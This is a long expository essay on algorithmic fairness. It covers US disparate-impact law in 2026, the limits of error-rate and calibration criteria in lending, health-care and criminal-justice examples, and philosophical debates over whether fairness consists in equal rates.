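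Former EEOC leaders reject this reasoning in a statement that Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They say that the Office offers no evidence that the established rules pressure employers to decide by race, and that it relies on an opinion in *Ricci* that only Justice Antonin Scalia signed. In their view, the majority in that case had already reconciled the two kinds of discrimination.

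The Office's position also contains a tension. It still allows a claim against an employer that refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact, but to avoid such a claim, an employer has to compare how different practices affect each race. The most defensible approach is probably to look for a better test, for instance by dropping a game that does not predict performance, instead of adjusting the results of a flawed one.

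### The law in late 2026

The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules, although the employment statute has not changed. A 2025 executive order called for scrutiny of disparate-impact liability. The CFPB then removed this liability from its credit rules, and that July 2026 change is now before the courts.

The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not permit claims based on effects alone. Critics told the agency that discrimination would become much harder to prove as lenders adopt AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). When a model makes the decision, there are no emails to reveal a motive, so statistics are often the only evidence. The CFPB's final rule also restricts special credit programmes that lenders had used to reach disadvantaged groups.

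The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. The guidelines generally require a formal validity study from an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact. The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination. Employers could justify a practice by showing that it is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and tests of aptitude or knowledge would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise.

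Federal agencies have begun to act on this view. Effective 31 July, the Office of Personnel Management removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

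Title VII remains in force. Husch Blackwell, a law firm, advises employers that the Office's opinion does not bind courts, that workers can still sue, and that states and cities can enforce their own laws. Rescinding the guidelines would remove the official source of the four-fifths rule, but not the three-step procedure that Congress wrote into the statute. An employer that relies on the rule alone therefore risks a disparate-impact claim even if its ratio is above 0.8, and a disparate-treatment claim if it uses race to raise a lower ratio.

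The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals more directly with the problem of missing data. It classes software for screening job applicants as high-risk, and it allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Act sets no numerical limit like four-fifths. Allowing developers to process sensitive data makes gaps between groups easier to measure, but it does not allow employers to set different thresholds for applicants of different ethnic origins.

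## How a satisfied constraint can still do harm

Some of pymetrics' models failed the four-fifths rule when used on real applicants. But even a model that meets its fairness constraint in use can leave the people the constraint was meant to protect no better off, and sometimes worse off.

### One cut-off, unequal error rates

Suppose a lender knows every applicant's true chance of repaying. In group A, 500 people have a chance of 0.8 and 500 a chance of 0.2. In group B, 250 people have a chance of 0.6 and 750 a chance of 0.2. The lender approves everyone whose chance is above 0.5.

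| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 500 | 250 |
| Approved and would repay | 400 | 150 |
| Everyone who would repay | 500 | 300 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 14% |

The lender holds everyone to the same standard and estimates every risk correctly, yet it violates equal opportunity by 30 percentage points because half of the people in group B who repay looked like bad risks, compared with a fifth of those in group A.

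Base rates only partly explain differences in true positive rates, which also depend on how risk is spread within each group. If 1,000 people each have a 0.3 chance of repaying and the lender's cutoff is higher than that, the lender approves nobody and the true positive rate is zero. If 300 people are certain to repay and 700 are certain not to, the lender approves the 300 and the rate is 100%. The base rate is 30% in both cases.

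A lender with a double standard would treat equally risky people from different groups differently near the cut-off, or margin. Error rates also average over people far from the margin, so they can differ between groups even when the lender applies the same standard to everyone. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) consider error rates a poor test of discrimination, partly because a group's false positive rate can fall when its situation gets worse. Suppose 1,000 Black defendants would not reoffend if released, and a court detains 300 of them. Police then start arresting Black people for minor drug offences, which brings in 500 new low-risk defendants who would not reoffend either, and the court releases them all. The false positive rate falls from 30% to 20%, although the only change is that police arrested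 500 more people.

A high false positive rate for a group also does not prove that a model has worse information about that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel predicted arrests for violent crime from ProPublica's Broward County data. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen person who was re-arrested scored higher than one who was not. This was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, although Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. Making the scores for Black defendants less informative equalised the false positive rates, but only once accuracy for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

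### The case for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using race or sex if it helps, and then applying one threshold to everyone. If the costs and benefits of a decision are the same for each person, this rule gives the best total result.

Suppose society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies detaining defendants whose risk of committing one is at least 25%. In the Broward County data, equalising false positive rates with the least overall harm would require thresholds of 17% for one race and 31% for the other. The paper assigns the lower threshold to Black defendants, but this must be a mistake, because it also concludes that white defendants would face too strict a standard. The court would then detain white defendants with a 20% risk and release Black defendants with a 30% risk, contrary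 to the 25% threshold in both cases. If most violent crime happens within communities, Black communities would suffer much of the harm from those releases.

This argument is strong when people agree on how much harm the decisions do. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different thresholds may be right when that harm differs, for example because detaining a single parent also hurts a child. They also accept that a lender might use different standards to improve the long-run distribution of wealth.

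A more serious weakness of using a single threshold is that the outcome depends on which facts the lender chooses to collect. Like the lender that gave everyone in a poor community the same low score, this lender could ignore whatever separates the 250 better applicants in B from the other 750. It would then give everyone in B a score of 0.3 and refuse them all, although its scores would still be calibrated within groups. Redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, worked similarly.

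Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that such a lender gives up profit, so it is not following their advice to use the best available estimates. But a lender can also leave out useful information through inexperience, or because collecting it costs money. An auditor who sees only the scores and outcomes would not know what was missing.

*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) measures how far a model's decisions differ from those of a single threshold applied to true probabilities. The lender could equalise the true positive rates in the table at 50% by refusing about 188 people in A who have an 80% chance of repaying. By this measure, about 9% of its 2,000 decisions would then differ from the single-threshold rule. But the probabilities depend on the recorded features, so if the records lacked the facts that distinguish applicants in B, the lender that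 refused all of B would get a perfect score.

### Equality by refusing more people

In the original lending example, the lender approves 500 people in A and 380 in B, an impact ratio of 0.76. It can raise the ratio to 0.80 by approving 20 more people in B, or by refusing 25 more in A, which helps nobody in B.

A program that maximises accuracy may still satisfy the constraint by refusing people in A. Suppose the lender can either refuse 25 people it currently approves in A or approve 20 people it currently refuses in B, picking them at random. Of the 25 people in A, 20 would have repaid and five would have defaulted, so refusing them adds a net 15 wrong decisions. Of the 20 people in B, about two would repay and 18 would default, so approving them adds a net 16. Both options satisfy the constraint equally well, but refusing people in A is slightly more accurate.

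Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down". They object to it when one group's loss is not necessary for another's gain. If the lender had money for only 880 loans, this objection would not apply to moving some of them from A to B, because each refusal in A would free the money for an approval in B.

Levelling down is hardest to defend in medicine. If a cancer test finds 90% of cancers in one group and 80% in another, missing more cancers in the first group would close the gap without helping any patient. Mittelstadt and colleagues also argue that such a remedy shows too little concern for the people affected, can stigmatise the group it is meant to help, and wastes an opportunity to address real disadvantage. They blame the way the field measures fairness, because a statistic that records only the gap between groups gives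 developers no reason to care how they close it.

Levelling down could be defended where people compete, because one group's loss can then be another's gain. If borrowers from A and B bid for the same houses, fewer loans in A might help buyers from B. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider whether levelling down could be justified as a way to bring about social change, but find that developers do not do the measurement or analysis needed to support such a defence.

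### Stricter limits that help neither group

In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) studied how each group's welfare changes as a developer tightens the tolerance ε. They measured welfare by the share of the group's members who receive the favourable decision. They used a support vector machine, which separates approvals from refusals with a boundary that has the widest possible margin, and limited unfairness with the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues.

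"Fair Classification and Social Welfare" (Hu and Chen, 2020) proves that a slightly stricter fairness limit ε can raise the model's training loss without changing anybody's decision. When a decision does change, someone in one group may be refused instead of approved, with no new approval in the other group. In some cases, tightening the limit leaves both groups and the decision-maker worse off. Always choosing the model with the smaller ε therefore violates the Pareto principle, a standard requirement in welfare economics that rules out choosing an option if everyone prefers another.

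In the Adult income data, Hu and Chen found that the share of favourable decisions in each group rose at some points and fell at others as they tightened the fairness constraint.

The covariance surrogate may explain some of these reversals, since it can change while selection rates stay the same. Hu and Chen say the problem extends to many other surrogates. A limit on actual selection rates can also cause such reversals, as it did when the lender with only strong and weak credit records refused everyone.

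Their measure of welfare also has a limitation. It counts every approval as a benefit, including a loan that ends in default.

### Minimum rates instead of equal rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equal rates with minimum rates. For selection rates, the constraint would be

selection rate in g ≥ r, for every group g,

where r is the lowest acceptable rate. If r is 0.40, the lender has to approve 20 more people in B. Refusing people in A brings it no closer to meeting the constraint, so it has no fairness reason to do so.

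A minimum selection rate can still cause harm, because about 18 of those 20 people would default if the lender chose them at random. A minimum true positive rate counts only people who would repay. But to raise B's rate from 80% to 85%, the lender has to find 15 more repayers, and if it chose at random among the people it refuses, it would have to approve 155 of them. Better information about applicants in B would make this much cheaper, so the minimum gives the lender a reason to collect it. Equalized odds does too, but it makes people in A worse off in the meantime.

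Requiring a minimum rate for every group does not prevent large gaps between groups. A lender that approved 90% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B would satisfy a minimum of 0.40. Someone also has to choose the minimum, r, which cannot be derived from another group's rate. For a cancer test, doctors might base it on the harm of a missed diagnosis. For loans, a reasonable minimum depends on how many applicants can afford to borrow.

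*Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) proposes equalising the groups' welfare, which takes benefits and harms into account. But requiring equal welfare does not alone prevent levelling down, because a decision-maker could meet the requirement by making the better-off group worse off. Minimum rates are preferable when a good decision for one person does not take a place from someone else.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

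A fairness constraint based on error rates also depends on the label being right. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted future medical costs. Black patients had less access to care, so they tended to cost less than equally sick white patients. As a result, the software gave them lower risk scores and was less likely to select them.

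A simplified example shows why the usual checks miss this. Suppose there are 1,000 white patients and 1,000 Black patients, and 200 in each group have serious needs. Among those with serious needs, 180 white patients and 120 Black patients have high costs, and nobody else does. A model that predicts high costs perfectly would give the following results.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
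| Selected for extra care | 180 | 120 |
| True positive rate, with high cost as the label | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, with high cost as the label | 0% | 0% |
| True positive rate, with serious need as the label | 90% | 60% |

The model satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity when measured against cost, but it misses 20 white patients and 80 Black patients when measured against need. Checking for demographic parity would reveal the problem here, because the two groups have equal needs.

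The real software also predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the bias would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, figures that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites.

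Those figures come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and Obermeyer and colleagues warned that other uses of such software might differ. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer's team later developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate. Changing the label therefore did more than any limit on errors in predicting cost could have.

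### Finding a better label

Researchers call this problem label bias, and Corbett-Davies and Goel describe it as perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They distinguish it from errors in a model's inputs, which are easier to correct. Suppose police arrest Black drug sellers more often than white ones who sell just as much. A model trained on accurate labels for violent crime can use race to learn to give past drug arrests less weight for Black defendants. The model cannot make this correction if the label it is trained to predict is itself drug arrests.

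Arrests for violent offences may be a better label than all arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that the racial make-up of people arrested for these offences matches what victims report.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* recommends asking whether the prediction target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating* describes AEquity, a tool that helps answer this question by comparing possible labels. Its developers tested it on the cost problem, using 1,024 patients (3% of the available data) to compare total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. They report that this sample was enough to identify the least biased label. But a count of conditions may also be biased, since a patient who never sees a doctor is unlikely to get a diagnosis.

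*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs also matters in the same health-care problem. For example, distance from a hospital could help predict cost because people who live far away seek less care, even if they are just as ill. Adding distance would then make the model better at predicting cost and possibly worse at finding sick patients. The advice to use all available information is therefore safest when the label is accurate.

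### Loans that lower credit scores

Even with an accurate label, a fair decision can harm people later. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, by Lydia Liu and colleagues, models this problem with one round of lending. A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. If the bank refuses someone, their score stays the same on average.

In their main simulation, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150. For a borrower with repayment chance p, the expected change is

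75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

A loan therefore raises the borrower's expected score only if p is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times as much as a repaid loan earns, the bank makes money only on borrowers with p above 0.8. Borrowers between two-thirds and 0.8 would benefit from loans that a profit-maximising bank refuses, so a fairness constraint that leads to a few more loans can help.

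Suppose a disadvantaged group has 1,000 people, and p is each person's probability of repaying a loan. In this group, 100 people have p = 0.9, 100 have p = 0.7, 300 have p = 0.5 and 500 have p = 0.2. The bank lends first to those most likely to repay.

| Selection rate | Lowest repayment chance approved | Average change in the group's credit score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | +5.25 |
| 20% | 0.7 | +6.00 |
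| 30% | 0.5 | +2.25 |
| 40% | 0.5 | −1.50 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −5.25 |

Without a constraint, the bank lends to 10% of the group. Raising the rate to 20% helps, but raising it to 40% to match another group's rate lowers the group's average score. Liu and colleagues call a fall in the average score "active harm". They call a gain smaller than the unconstrained bank would produce "relative harm", which happens here at a rate of 30%.

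Demographic parity is most likely to cause active harm when the disadvantaged group is small. Changing the majority's selection rate would cost the bank a lot of profit, so it mostly changes the smaller group's rate instead. Equal opportunity can also lead to too many loans to the disadvantaged group, or to too few if that group has a lower selection rate but a higher true positive rate.

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity changed their average about as much as unconstrained lending did. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent more cautiously and neither constraint lowered their average score.

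The scores and repayment rates were real, but Liu and colleagues chose the 75-point gain and 150-point loss. The simulation shows that harm is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. It may also understate the value of a loan that lets someone start a business or build a credit history. If a bank underestimates how many people in a group would repay, fairness constraints are more likely to help, because the bank would otherwise lend to too few of them.

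Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, show that later effects can also favour fairness. A lender that approves more disadvantaged applicants may earn less today, but more from them later if the loans improve their prospects. Under a rule that helps the worst-off group and never lowers any group's acceptance rate, putting enough weight on fairness reduces the lender's later losses if approving disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point leaves them less costly to the lender than refusing them would.

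A rule that equalises the groups may reduce lending to the advantaged group, in which case the lender's gain from the disadvantaged group must also outweigh its loss from the advantaged one. This is another argument for raising low rates instead of merely closing gaps.

However, borrowers may not benefit when the lender does. Valdrighi and colleagues found that if a lender measures its loss by prediction errors, that loss can fall because applicants' prospects have worsened. For example, someone whose finances collapse after a default is easier to refuse correctly the next time they apply.

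### Limiting the later effects directly

A lender that cares about later effects can build them into its goal. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average improvement while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. In the table, the bank would lend to 20% of the group if that limit allowed. This avoids the harm from too many loans, but the lender must reliably predict how each loan will affect the borrower.

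Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, replace that prediction with past data. Their method, ELF, is a Seldonian algorithm, so it returns a model only if a test on separate data supports it. The lender records a later outcome for past applicants, such as their savings rate two years after the decision. It can then require that, in each group,

average later outcome under the new model ≥ τ,

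where τ might be the average under the old model.

The records show only what happened under the old model's decisions, so ELF gives more weight to decisions that the new model would make more often. If the old model approved a certain kind of applicant half the time and the new one would do so 80% of the time, each approved applicant of that kind counts 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 times, and each refused one 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 times. The method can't evaluate approvals for people the old model always refused, which is a serious problem for a lender that has always used a fixed threshold.

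Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in US foster care, predicting who would have a full-time job after leaving. They required later outcomes to improve for both Black and white youth. In 500 trials of the main experiment, ELF never returned a model that violated either requirement. The methods that enforced ordinary fairness definitions always violated the requirement for Black youth. With 1,000 records, ELF was 83% accurate, while the other methods were more than 90% accurate, but the difference shrank with more data. With 4,096 records, ELF returned a model 91% of the time.

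Weber and colleagues created artificial later outcomes for this test by adding a fixed benefit for every positive prediction to a random number. A new model could therefore meet the requirement by giving each race at least as many positive predictions as the old one did, which amounts to a minimum selection rate. The competing methods were not designed to meet that minimum, and the test did not include decisions that help some people and hurt others, as loans do.

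ELF's guarantee also assumes that decisions will affect people in the future as they did in the past. A lender that wants to know how loans affect borrowers after ten years has to rely on loans made at least ten years ago, when wages, interest rates and house prices may have been very different.

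## Does fairness consist in equal rates?

Most of the harms described so far came from limiting the wrong rate, or from closing a gap in a way that helped nobody. Some philosophers make the more basic objection that fairness does not consist in equal rates, and that a prediction method can therefore be perfectly fair even if almost every rate differs between groups.

### Coins and rooms

Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) collects eleven proposed statistical criteria and looks for a clearly fair method that violates them. Hedden imagines giving each person a coin and assigning them to one of two rooms, both at random. Each coin is biased and labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict how each person's coin will land. The obvious method is to use the label as the person's score and predict heads whenever it is above 0.5. On average,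 no other method would be right as often, and this one ignores the rooms.

In Hedden's example, room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains ten people with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in exactly these proportions, ten people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who get heads) | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
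| Selection rate (share predicted to get heads) | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 9/10 = 90% | 6/10 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Precision | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 4/20 = 20% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Of the eleven criteria, only calibration within groups holds. The impossibility theorems do not explain why the other ten fail, because the base rates are equal. The error rates differ because most coins in room A are far from 0.5 and therefore easy to predict, while every coin in room B is close to 0.5.

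Equalising the error rates would require worse predictions. For example, the predictor could call tails for 37% of the coins labelled 0.75 and heads for 30% of those labelled 0.125. Both rooms would then have a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%. But wrong predictions in room A would double from four to eight, without benefiting anyone in room B.

Hedden concludes that none of the criteria, except perhaps calibration within groups, is necessary for fairness. His claim is only about unfairness to people because of their group, and it applies to predictions, not to what someone does with them. He accepts that a violated criterion can be evidence of unfairness, for instance if it leads an auditor to discover that a model relies on proxies for race.

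### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that a coin's bias is a fact about that coin alone, which someone could measure by tossing it a thousand times. A court can't release the same defendant a thousand times and count the arrests, so its software has to rely on what similar people did. Viganò and colleagues compare two car insurers. One sets a driver's premium from that driver's own record. The other uses the accidents of people of the same age and sex, so it charges careful drivers for what others did.

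Viganò and colleagues think people have a claim to be treated as individuals, so judging them by data about others is wrong unless something outweighs that claim. Many things can. For example, an emergency doctor should use statistics about a patient's race if they improve the chance of saving the patient's life. But a practice that needs a justification may have to meet extra conditions, such as keeping the harm of mistakes in proportion across groups, and equalized odds could be one way to do that. Viganò and colleagues claim only that an example about coins cannot rule this out.

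Their distinction is hard to apply, because even an insurer that looks only at a driver's own record usually knows from other drivers that past accidents predict future ones. Hedden's article also contains an answer to it. An ordinary, well-calibrated model of loan default, trained on other people's records, can have different error rates for two rooms of applicants even if the applicants were assigned to the rooms at random. But no applicant is treated unfairly because of their room. If judging people by data about others is wrong, it is equally wrong in both rooms.

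A better reply is that race is not like room membership. Hedden concedes that room membership has no history of oppression behind it and does not affect how anyone's coin lands. Being in room B affects only a single guess about a coin. But Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of their textbook, that race and gender can limit access to jobs, education, credit and housing all at once. If members of a group have four-fifths of other people's chance of getting each of these four things, and the outcomes are independent, they have 41% of other people's chance of getting all four.

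The labels in Hedden's example are also the best information anyone could have, which is rarely true of a real model's inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Lazar and Stone's argument that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. It also describes Grant's point that reliable borrowers in poor neighbourhoods struggle to prove they are reliable, because they lack the records lenders look for. People in room B would have a similar complaint if someone had smudged their labels and could easily clean them.

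Hedden proves that fairness does not require equal error rates by giving one fair case in which they are unequal. But this case does not show that unequal error rates in a real court or bank are harmless.

### What to believe and what to do

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) defends comparing error rates without treating the comparison as a definition of fairness. She begins with a medical test given to 100 people from each of two groups.

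| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive result | 60 | 16 |
| Healthy, positive result | 20 | 5 |
| Sick, negative result | 6 | 22 |
| Healthy, negative result | 14 | 57 |
| Precision | 75% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 59% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 9% | 58% |

A positive result means almost the same thing for both groups, so a doctor who sees one can be about 75% confident that the patient is sick. According to Hellman, the doctor then knows what to believe but not what to do. The right action depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. She gives the example of a doctor who thinks it very unlikely that a baby has caught rabies from a bat, but treats the baby anyway because untreated rabies is fatal. Similarly, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one.

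Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which is about 6.5 for Greens and 0.14 for Blues. If the same numbers came from a parole system that kept everyone with a positive result in prison, the system would seem to give much less weight to the freedom of harmless Greens than to that of harmless Blues.

But the ratio also depends on base rates, and 66% of Greens are sick compared with 38% of Blues. The ratio can differ between groups even when base rates are equal. In Hedden's example, it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the predictor favours nobody. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself. The data may be biased, or the system may be compounding an earlier injustice. She thinks the best remedy is usually greater accuracy, which may require using race. If unstable housing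 predicts reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones, a model that includes each defendant's race can give housing no weight for Black defendants. She argues that US constitutional law allows more use of race than developers assume, although specific statutes, such as those on lending, can still forbid it.

Hellman and Hedden therefore agree that unequal error rates can be a warning sign. They disagree mainly about calibration. Hedden thinks a score that means different things for different groups amounts to treating people differently because of their group. Hellman responds with the example of an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. A well-prepared man may lose the chance to stand out from men who know less. But if the people reading the grades do not know who is a man, a well-prepared woman loses the same chance, so the complaint belongs to well-prepared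 students of either sex. Lippert-Rasmussen adds in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that people do not usually regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias.

Calibration also guarantees less than it seems to. *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Hu's objection that scores may be calibrated for Black and white people, and for men and women, but only perfectly accurate scores can be calibrated for every group a person belongs to. Multicalibration extends the guarantee to many more groups, but not to all.

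### The argument against equal false positive rates

The philosopher Robert Long goes further than Hellman. According to Raghavan's summary, Long argues that a fair procedure requires calibration and that differences in error rates are irrelevant to its fairness.

The case for a single threshold supports this view. A court that applies one threshold to everyone may needlessly detain more members of one group, but it does not value their freedom less than other people's.

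*Algorithmic Fairness* reports that Long does support different thresholds when the same mistake harms one group more than another. By the same calculation that sets the lender's threshold, if a crime and a needless detention are equally harmful, the court should detain people whose risk is above 50%. If a needless detention does twice as much harm to members of a poor group, perhaps because they are more likely to lose their jobs, the threshold for that group should be 67%. Equal concern for everyone can therefore require different thresholds for different groups, although the law may not allow them.

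Raghavan also quotes a reply from Srebro, who helped invent post-processing for equalized odds. Srebro says the group with more errors is "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. This raises the question of who should reduce the uncertainty, though it does not show that the court's threshold is wrong. If the court could separate dangerous from harmless defendants by spending more on interviews, people in the group with more needless detentions would have a good claim to that spending. Long's argument is therefore stronger against equalising error rates by adjusting thresholds than against measuring those rates.

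### The same numbers in two different uses

Castro argues that the standard measures cannot distinguish a fair use of a prediction from an unfair one. One of his examples is an imaginary pretrial tool.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, re-arrested | 160 | 40 |
| High risk, not re-arrested | 40 | 10 |
| Low risk, re-arrested | 20 | 20 |
| Low risk, not re-arrested | 80 | 80 |
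| Re-arrest rate among high-risk defendants | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

Castro then imagines a similar tool that predicts violent crime and has a higher false positive rate for men than for women. The authorities offer high-risk people free anger-management counselling instead of jailing them. Some men will be offered counselling they don't need, but they can decline it. This seems fair, even if the false positive rates are again 33% for men and 11% for women.

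Now suppose a court uses the predictions to deny bail, and equalises the false positive rates by jailing women at a lower level of risk than men. Some women then go to jail only because men commit more violent crimes. Equal false positive rates are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

Castro makes the same argument about calibration. Where policing is biased, a tool calibrated for re-arrest can still overstate how often Black defendants reoffend. A tool that corrected for this bias would be fairer, but it would fail the calibration test because Black defendants it rated low-risk would be re-arrested more often than white defendants with the same rating. Hedden could reply that the corrected tool may be calibrated for actual reoffending, which is what matters. But nobody has a record of all reoffending, so an auditor could not check this.

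According to Castro, the measures fail because they test only whether a rule applies equally to everyone, not whether the rule is good. He would ask whether the rule takes account of the needs of people who are worse off, places arbitrary burdens on anyone, or helps continue an oppressive practice. The measures can help an investigator decide where to look. If a calibrated tool has unequal false positive rates, the groups probably differ in some important way. The investigator should then find out which group is worse off and whether the tool adds to its burdens. Castro thinks COMPAS fails this test, while the offer of counselling would probably pass it.

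This approach gives a developer no number to aim for, and two careful investigators could reach different conclusions. But any statistic calculated only from people's groups, predictions and outcomes gives the same result for the bail tool and a counselling tool with identical counts. To tell them apart, someone has to consider what happens to people after the prediction.

### Looking beyond the decision

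Other critics object to judging a decision in isolation from the society around it. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, calls the usual approach "formal algorithmic fairness". It takes a court's or company's data, groups and task as given, and doesn't examine how they came about.

*Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveys 58 publications that criticise technical approaches to fairness, several of which discuss criminal justice. In one, Green and Hu argue that using even accurate predictions of reoffending punishes Black people for having lived in conditions that lead to crime. In another, Ochigame and colleagues object that researchers who certify a risk score as fair draw attention away from reforms such as ending cash bail, abolishing mandatory minimum sentences and shortening prison terms. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025)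 argues that the statistical properties of algorithms are at best loosely related to what happens to people.

Researchers could answer part of this objection with better measurement. Ferrara criticises fairness research for treating people as isolated cases, and gives the example of a navigation app that sends pedestrians away from one neighbourhood's shops. The app makes no decision about any shopkeeper, but researchers could still measure how it redistributes customers. No measure of this kind can settle whether a court should jail people for crimes they have not yet committed.

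Green proposes starting from the injustice behind the numbers and asking which reforms would reduce it. A reform can change the decision or its consequences without changing the model. For example, if a higher-risk COMPAS rating added a year in jail, Black defendants who would not be re-arrested would spend on average about two and a half months longer in jail because of their ratings than white defendants who would not be re-arrested. If the rating added a month instead, the difference would be less than a week, even though the model and the gap in false positive rates would stay the same.

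Raghavan describes a similar proposal by Mayson, who would treat a high risk score as a sign that someone needs support, not as grounds for blame. The impossibility theorems would still apply to the scores, but a mistake would usually do less harm. It could still matter who was left out, especially if there were not enough support for everyone.

Hedden reaches a similar practical conclusion for a different reason. He compares a prediction system to a congestion charge that reduces traffic but costs poor drivers a larger share of their income. He thinks a government would do better to charge everyone and cut taxes for people on low incomes than to exempt poor drivers. In the same way, a government could keep an accurate risk score and address racial inequality through reparations or criminal justice reform. Hedden would call the score fair and look for the injustice outside it, whereas Green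 considers what happens outside the score part of the question of fairness.

Both approaches depend on someone having the power to make the larger change. Hedden admits that reparations may be politically impossible and that the company designing a risk score cannot change national policy. Raghavan adds that companies may have neither the expertise nor the incentive to reform the social conditions behind their data. A developer told to wait for such reforms could do nothing, so there is still a case for changing the model.

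### When equal selection rates are a reasonable aim

In *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, Foulds and Pan (2020) explicitly defend demographic parity, which few researchers have done. They first distinguish a prediction from the decision that follows. An accurate prediction matches the label, but a decision also distributes something valuable, such as a university place. A university can therefore have good reasons to depart from the labels, even if it could predict them perfectly.

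Foulds and Pan's main example is predicting students' grades. Poverty, racism and chronic stress can lower a student's performance, so a model that predicts grades accurately will reproduce the effects of those conditions. They borrow an image that goes back to a 1965 speech by President Lyndon Johnson. Two people run a 100-yard race, one with shackled legs. When the judges stop the race, the shackled runner has covered 10 yards and the other 50. Removing the shackles makes the rest of the race equal but leaves one runner 40 yards behind.

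Like Weerts and colleagues, they defend parity when labels come from subjective and possibly prejudiced judgements, such as whether a résumé suits a job.

The race analogy is a strong argument for addressing disadvantage, but equal admission rates may not be the best way to do it. A university could meet the target by admitting the best-prepared members of the disadvantaged group, who may have been the least disadvantaged. It would also have to help students who arrived less well prepared. Foulds and Pan claim only that demographic parity is reasonable in at least some settings, and they reject the idea that a formula can solve the problem by itself.

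There is also a practical argument for constraints. No one can check whether a developer has kept a promise to "consider fairness," but one who promises a gap of no more than 0.05 may have to explain a gap of 0.12. ProPublica's journalists could count COMPAS's errors without access to its formula, and their counts started a public argument. Raghavan reports that opponents of risk assessment in Philadelphia's bail system later used the conflict between fairness measures as evidence in court. Measures can therefore help people who want to abolish a system as well as those who want to adjust it.

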